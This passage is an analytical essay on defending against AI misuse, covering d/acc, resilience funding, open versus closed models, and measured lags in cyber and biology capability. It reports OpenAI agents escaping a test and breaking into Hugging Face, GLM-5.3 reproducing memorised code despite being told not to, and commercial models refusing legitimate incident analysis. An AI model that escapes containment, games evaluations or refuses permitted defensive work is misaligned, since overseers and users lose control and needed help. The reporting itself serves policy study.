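Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added the condition that defensive technologies should not concentrate power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that meet this condition, an approach he called *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc. He looked for them in physical infrastructure, biology, cybersecurity and the defence of public information. Indoor air filters are a good example, because they protect everyone in the room and nobody has to decide who deserves protection. A surveillance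 system might also stop attackers, but it would give its operators power over everyone else.

Both approaches depend on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones. This is easy for an air filter but hard for a model that finds software flaws, because attackers and defenders can both use it. In such cases the result depends on who gets the technology first and how quickly they use it. Buterin's condition makes the choice harder, because restricting the model to trusted defenders gives power to whoever selects them.

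In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin, a leading advocate of building defences, considered what to do if AI advanced too fast for them to keep up. He preferred to begin with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he favoured hardware that would let international bodies delay AI by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

### Using a better model against a weaker one

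If leading developers stay ahead, defenders could always have a better model than most attackers. Toner gives the example of using a future Claude model's biomedical knowledge to develop a vaccine against a virus engineered with an earlier model. She thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparation.

A model can find a software flaw or suggest a vaccine, but people still have to turn its answer into working protection. The software supplier must write and test a fix, and a hospital must install it without interrupting care. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. If designing a vaccine took two months and everything else took ten, a model that did the design instantly would shorten the wait from twelve months to ten. Faster trials or a factory built in advance might save more time.

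Organisations must also be able to afford the better defence. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that many large companies can spend heavily on cybersecurity, but others will find it much harder to adopt AI defences quickly enough. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* that OpenAI has promised a billion dollars in subsidised cyber tools, training and support through its Daybreak programme, starting with US operators of essential services.

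Some protections work even if the attacker has the better AI model. A well-made mask works against an airborne virus whether or not AI helped design the virus, and a hospital's backup generator works whoever attacked the power grid. If the buffer before the capability spreads might be short, it makes sense to start with measures like these, which already exist and are useful against many threats.

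### Is the buffer unfair or too short?

Some critics call the buffer unjust. They say that talk of terrorists distracts from everyday harms such as the loss of personal data, and that the public should not have to rely on profit-driven companies. The first complaint is easier to answer, because a government can pass a privacy law and stockpile masks in the same year. The second is stronger, because while only a few companies have a capability, they largely decide which defenders can use it and on what terms. Toner's approach reduces this dependence by giving much of the work to local governments, start-ups and other organisations, but does not remove it.

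Others think the buffer will be too short, because open models may catch up within a year, before an operator could replace an old water system. One reply is that the buffer can start before the first dangerous model exists, if forecasters see it coming. Another is that unfinished preparations still help. If half of a region's hospitals have backup power when an attack comes, their patients are safer. Neither reply works for a defence that needs many years of construction before it protects anyone, which is where a modest delay would be most valuable.

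A more pessimistic version of this objection is that attack is so much easier than defence that no realistic buffer would be enough. Society already has many serious weaknesses that few people exploit, which suggests that attackers with both the skill and the desire to cause mass harm are rare. But cheap models could give that skill to people who want to cause mass harm and currently can't.

Better defences could also encourage AI companies to take more risks or relax their safeguards. For now, the risk of lawsuits and reputational damage gives them strong reasons not to, and no existing defence covers every route to a catastrophe. The danger is greater if companies can cite spending on resilience to argue against regulation.

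### Who is paying for preparation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has made the largest promises. In October 2025 it pledged 25 billion dollars to health and AI resilience together. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least 1 billion dollars that year across several programmes, including life sciences and jobs, as Observer reported in *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away only about 7.6 million dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no company could deal with the new threats alone and called for a "society-wide response", according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*.

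The sums for resilience are much smaller so far. In mid-2026 Zaremba wrote in an essay that the Foundation was finalising more than 130 million dollars in resilience grants, about half a per cent of the 25 billion dollar pledge. The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money will go towards defences against misuse. The essay does not name any recipients, and at the start of October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still linked to it as the programme's latest news.

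One recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has published the details of its 17.2 million dollar grant to speed up a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The system reads the genetic material in a sample without searching for a particular virus, so it could detect an engineered one that appears on no list. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* sets out a plan for the coming year to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend nasal sampling to three more cities. Most of the time saved would come from better transport, automation and data handling, with little new research. SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would cost far more.

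The grant creates a possible conflict of interest, because another division of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. SecureBio says that the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, that the money can go only to detection, and that the grant does not limit what SecureBio's staff can publish. These are sensible protections, but staff could still become more lenient towards a funder without being asked to. The Foundation also benefits financially from OpenAI's success, because its wealth is largely in the company's shares.

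OpenAI the company funds resilience work separately from the Foundation. It led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a start-up working on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The company is also paying the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, to develop an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used…*.

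OpenAI has also adopted some of Buterin's vocabulary. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, uses "defensive acceleration" to describe a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model. Because OpenAI decides who may use the model, the programme fits Bostrom's principle better than Buterin's.

The UK government has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will work on detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic are each adding £100 million in credits for their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The credits will help researchers analyse data and design treatments, but the lab will need cash for staff and laboratory work.

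## The case for ordinary safeguards and open models

Wastewater sampling, backup generators and masks work whether or not anyone restricts AI models. Some researchers therefore want governments to build such defences through ordinary laws and budgets, and to leave developers largely free to release what they make. They accept that people will misuse AI, but argue that an attacker needs much more than a capable model, that institutions have adjusted to dangerous tools before, and that the controls needed to keep a cheap capability scarce are expensive and unreliable.

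Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. Thompson believes this justifies extraordinary measures, including rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

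### What counts as extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more it has of three features, especially if something less restrictive would also work. The first is precaution, which means restricting people because of a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. The second is burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product somebody else could misuse. The third is relying on emergency declarations or executive orders that bypass the normal process of government.

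The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline had all three features. The government acted on a report of a test without a known attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch acted alone. By contrast, testing models before release ranks low on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, and they call US export controls on chips a modest intervention.

The criteria work less well on measures that Kapoor and Narayanan support. A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would also be precautionary and burden firms that have hurt nobody, yet both men want better screening. The main differences are that screening costs honest customers little and that a legislature can debate the requirement first.

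### Uranium and encryption

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for keeping a dangerous technology scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan note that this has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The system was at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match a frontier model within months.

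This argument is slightly overstated, because advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too. But the computing needed for a fixed AI capability falls severalfold a year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to keep capable models scarce for long, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and decide which models companies could release. They ask supporters of scarcity where they would stop, for example whether every new model would need approval or researchers would need permission to move abroad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly answer this by suggesting a ban only on open models with the abilities of an expert virologist, though a government might not keep to that limit.

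Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It restricted exports, proposed that every product include a way in for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The precedent is a good warning about the harm of restricting a useful technology, but a weaker guide to the harm of leaving one unrestricted, because nobody could start an epidemic with an encryption program. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a contrasting case, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led the country to accept more FBI surveillance.

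### What they would do instead

After the first internet worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Some of the testing tools were dangerous too. *Fuzzers*, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test.

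Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The two expect another rough period with AI, in which schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at risk. They want experts to use AI to test these organisations' defences as well as those of technology companies, and they want more rewards for people who report flaws. For biology, they propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

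Most of this would fit on Toner's list, but Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Toner about delaying access. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, but they think it gains a few months at most.

### Open models in the hands of defenders

Supporters of open models add that restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Their best example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to a widely repeated account, Hugging Face defended itself with an open model because it could not get adequate help from closed ones.

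Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* gives a looser version from an executive at the database company Neo4j, who attributes the problem to a lack of access to capable enough frontier models rather than to blocked requests.

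Hugging Face has an interest in the story, since its business depends on open models. Fortune noted that the company did not name the American model that had refused its requests, so the refusal is hard for others to check. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. If OpenAI had done so beforehand, the staff might not have needed another model. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted in the same report, argued that American developers should move to tiered access instead of removing the safeguards.

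But trusted access does not provide everything an open model does. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, the attack data and the passwords and keys mentioned in the records stayed on its systems. The company advised other defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an attack, according to SC Media. This is a strong argument for having good open models, but not for publishing the most capable model in the world, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being somewhat behind the leading American models.

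Anyone can also inspect an open model. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that everyone can see an open model's weaknesses, and that people can fix what they can see. This has worked for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, and most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and code secret. Independent researchers can still learn much from the weights. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says open models have played a key part in research on how models work internally. But even after a developer corrects a model, attackers can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

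The most obvious advantage of open models is their lower cost. The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. A security team with a small budget could also save money if it had staff who could run the model.

In July 2026 Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir and other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, arguing among other things that they prevent the gains from AI being concentrated in a few hands. Anthropic was the only major AI developer that had not signed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Anthropic says that it has never sought a ban, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, considers this position effectively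 a ban. That view has some merit, because a developer whose closed model fails a test can add filters on its servers, whereas the main remedy for an open model may be not to publish it. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both allow anyone to publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it does well when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

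### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos when it announced the model in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that existing trouble would have accelerated without a sudden jump in risk.

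Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August while it tested the safeguards. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert argued that a model of roughly Mythos's ability had been freely available for over a month and little had visibly changed. He thought people who warned against open weights were "set up to be wrong", because they had in effect predicted that such models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a new scale.

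The test was indirect. An open release of Mythos in April would have come with almost no warning, but by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had had months to use Mythos to look for flaws and fix them. A quiet September is therefore compatible with the view that an open release in April would have gone badly and that the delay helped. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert himself had called it a "total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do.

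Within weeks of his post, researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including two in PHP, the language behind most websites. Attackers were soon exploiting them. On 30 October Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), where he largely stood by what he had written but was now nervous about it. He dropped the word "fine", which he had never defined and which understated the turbulence to anyone not already expecting it. He now described an expensive change in how people work with software, forced on the whole industry. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted an unstable period without predicting ruin.

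He distinguished between a flaw and a disaster. In one experiment he cited, Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, and then do something harmful with the files. He also pointed out that the trouble had so far been limited to organisations that run large digital products and that public infrastructure had not gone down, though he said this could change.

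October's events do not settle the argument about open weights. According to Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026), the security company Wiz found the PHP flaws with its own AI tool and with models from Google and OpenAI. This is evidence that AI has made serious flaws easier to find, but it does not show that publishing GLM-5.3's weights caused the damage.

### The 2024 case against alarm about biology

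*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published evidence that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack and found it thin. The review covered four studies of whether language models help people plan such an attack. In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found on the internet alone.

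Later studies did make that comparison. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The second group's plans did not score significantly better. OpenAI found no significant uplift from GPT-4 among 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for others to judge the result.

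Peppin and colleagues also stressed that a plan is only an early step. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have. They were also sceptical of specialised biological models, whose predictions often failed in the laboratory. They concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk, and called for studies of the whole path to an attack.

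That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but a small study can miss a moderate effect, so "no significant uplift" does not mean no uplift. The results also concern models that developers have since far surpassed. OpenAI's "on the cusp" assessment, which Toner cited, came only a few months after the review. Researchers have since tested novices in a real laboratory.

Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, has since returned to the subject with Narayanan. He now accepts that AI may lower some of the barriers to information, but still thinks that the later steps are the main obstacle. He also calls for more action than before, arguing that governments should tighten controls on those steps immediately. This advice holds whether or not the sceptics were right about the models.

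### Quiet months and rare disasters

The absence of a disaster so far is good evidence against frequent dangers but almost no evidence against rare ones. If an event happens at random *r* times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ. If open models caused an average of five serious break-ins a month, the chance of a month with none would be under 1 per cent, so such a month would be strong evidence against that rate. If they caused an average of one catastrophic epidemic every ten years, the chance of a month with none would be over 99 per cent, almost the same as if the danger did not exist.

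Watching and measuring makes sense for ordinary hacking. A column in Lawfare recommends this approach to the government, which could count how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are and whether suppliers fix them. The same policy works badly for an engineered pandemic, where the first clear evidence could be millions of deaths. The history of worms and fuzzers isn't very reassuring here either, because engineers can rewrite a browser in a week, but as *Some thoughts on open-source AI* points out, the human body remains a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target.

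### Who would do the work

Kapoor and Narayanan raise the other weakness themselves. Their approach needs the legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and officials to get warnings quickly to hospitals and schools. They describe a US government weakened by decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures, whose efforts at resilience have been underwhelming. Even measures that both sides support, such as audits and transparency rules, had produced no concrete federal action when they wrote. They suspect that this is why restrictions on AI companies look so attractive, since a president can impose them alone.

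They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than give up on it, and they argue that scarcity is fragile too, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could end it. Both points are reasonable, but repairing policymaking may take longer than the few months of warning they expect. Late in 2026, Leiserson was still urging Congress in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026) to strengthen the institutions that deal with cyberattacks.

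Open models do not fill this gap by themselves. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that local governments and the volunteers who maintain free software may lack expertise as well as tools. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*, Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum says the gap between large and small companies is widening. A hospital with no security staff can download GLM-5.3 for free, but has nobody to run it or install the fixes.

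## How long defenders have before open models catch up

A hospital with nobody to install fixes needs time to find someone. How much time it has depends partly on the *lag*, the period between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Supporters of scarcity want to lengthen the lag, Toner wants society to use it to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. The best measurements of the lag so far are for hacking.

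### Short tasks and a simulated break-in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is its first public analysis of the lag. It covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out.

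AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. It sorted the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

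GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February. This four-month lag was similar at all four levels. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, on overall ability.

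AISI also tested the models on a much longer task, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack.

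From these results AISI concluded that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new, so its lag on that test was more than seven months.

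AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lack the staff and security software that would oppose a real attacker. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may slightly underestimate what they can do. It also warns that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

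### What a run costs

The open models were much cheaper to use. AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. For the short tasks, it included only those that both models solved every time.

| Test | Closed model (dollars) | Open model (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: 85 | GLM-5.2: 46 |
| Simulated attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: 85 | V4-Pro: 1.19 |
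| One short task | Opus 4.6: 15.17 | GLM-5.2: 6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: 12.50 | V4-Pro: 0.28 |

An attempt at the simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did not get as far. The short tasks are a fairer comparison, and V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper on those. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

### Why long tasks show a longer lag

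Small differences in reliability become large over a long task. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent of the time. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But if an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it, the first model succeeds about 72 per cent of the time (0.99³²) and the second about 19 per cent (0.95³²). Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the true difference may be smaller, but short tasks barely test the ability to recover. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because a step was too hard or because they lost track of a long plan.

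Models can also do well on short tasks by remembering the answer. The testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code recalled from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so recall shortens the measured lag between open and closed models only if open models depend on it more.

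Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 long attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular saw the same kind of progress begin among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

### Two measurements from Epoch AI

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model.

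The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI used a lenient rule, under which an open model had caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found a lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the general lag grew slightly, while the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank.

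Epoch AI thinks its figure may still be too low, because leading companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. It adds that some providers run open models badly, which can make them look worse than they are. In October 2026, the research company Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its index to private questions or hidden answers. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the best downloadable open models then scored 32, compared with 58 for the leading closed model.

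Epoch AI measures cyber capability with a version of the index built from security tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

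This lag looks longer than the four months AISI found on short tasks, partly because of the dates used. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, and a lag counted back from the present grows until the next good open model appears. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. By that method, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August, was a little under six months behind GPT-5.4 and about four months behind GPT-5.5.

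Open models can be further behind in ability even when the lag in months is shorter. If ability doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the best closed model is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). AISI measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of expert work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its doubling-time estimate from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. Under the earlier estimate, a lag of 8 months puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2. Under the later one, a lag of 5.5 months puts them ahead by a factor of about 2.25. So defenders may have less time than in 2025 and face at least as large a jump in ability when open models catch up.

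### Adapting an attack to a new target

After researchers disclosed the PHP flaws in October 2026, the security vendor Hacktron tested a more practical skill, adapting a known exploit to a new target. An exploit for these flaws rarely works on a second target without changes, because each server's memory is laid out differently. Frontier models adapted the exploit in hours, while the open models Hacktron tried never managed it. The open models' failure is reassuring, and it was reported by a company that benefits when customers worry about attacks. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

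The test can't be used to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones, because the open models failed it altogether. In July, after watching several models attack another program, Hacktron had informally guessed that the lag was about four months. Only closed models completed that attack, though two open ones got part of the way.

Open models do better on some other attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. Organisations therefore cannot assume that they have the same amount of time to prepare for every kind of attack.

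### Checking Anthropic's forecast

In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months. It had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), so the estimate implied a date between October 2026 and April 2027.

The first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, arrived much sooner, on 23 April. AISI counted it alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps it had seen. Open models took longer. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models.

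GLM-5.3 followed at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the evidence is good. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for Chrome almost as often as Mythos Preview did. Kumari reports that on a harder internal test it took full control of a program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

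Judged by the ability to write exploits, an open model caught up at least a month before the start of Anthropic's range. The broader evidence is less clear: GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, and two rivals are hardly "many other companies". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still expected China to match Mythos "within months". Either way, defenders who planned on having twelve months would have had less time than they expected.

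### Why the lag is not the whole buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer can start well before any model has the capability. If forecasters predict the capability a year before the first closed model with it is released, and open models match that model six months after its release, defenders have eighteen months. In a modest example from Irregular's results, a defender who took GPT-5.2's progress in December 2025 as a warning had about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while one who waited for Mythos Preview had under five.

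Restricting the first model also gives defenders a head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, which is very little time to repair anything. But one company's restraint cannot stop a competitor from selling a similar model. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

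The buffer can also end early, because people can get more out of a model that is already public. They can write better software around it, for example to let it keep notes or check its own work, or pay for more tokens. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested GPT-5.3-Codex with a larger token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with two million tokens the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours.

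Lyptus estimates that ability at a given budget has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months, longer than the upper end of AISI's range for the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and an open one might gain less. Closed models benefit from larger budgets too, so the lag may not change. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. But an attacker who needs only a fixed capability does not have to match the frontier. At V4-Pro's advertised price, a hundred full runs of the simulated attack would cost about $119.

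Open models also become widely available gradually. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so most people would have to rent the hardware to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the frontier within a year or less. A criminal group willing to rent processors can use a new open model on the day of its release, while someone who wants to work unobserved at home may have to wait several months more for a comparable model.

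Nobody appears to have measured a comparable lag for biological ability. AISI warns that its cyber results cannot be applied to other fields, and Epoch AI's four-month figure is for general ability. Researchers could compare open and closed models on written biology questions, but defenders need to know how much each model helps a person in a laboratory, and measuring that would take a new trial with volunteers for each model. Some specialised biological tools may have no lag, because their developers publish the weights from the start.

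## Whether controls on synthetic DNA can stop a biological attack

An AI model can only give advice about biology. An attacker still has to obtain genetic material, cells and equipment, and then do the laboratory work well enough to produce a working pathogen. Controls on materials therefore apply whether the attacker's advice came from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous request.

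The laboratory work is an obstacle too, and one research group has measured how much AI models help novices with it.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus used was harmless. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people assessing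 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), so there was no sign on this measure that the models helped.

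Other results were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to AI could also make no difference or reduce success.

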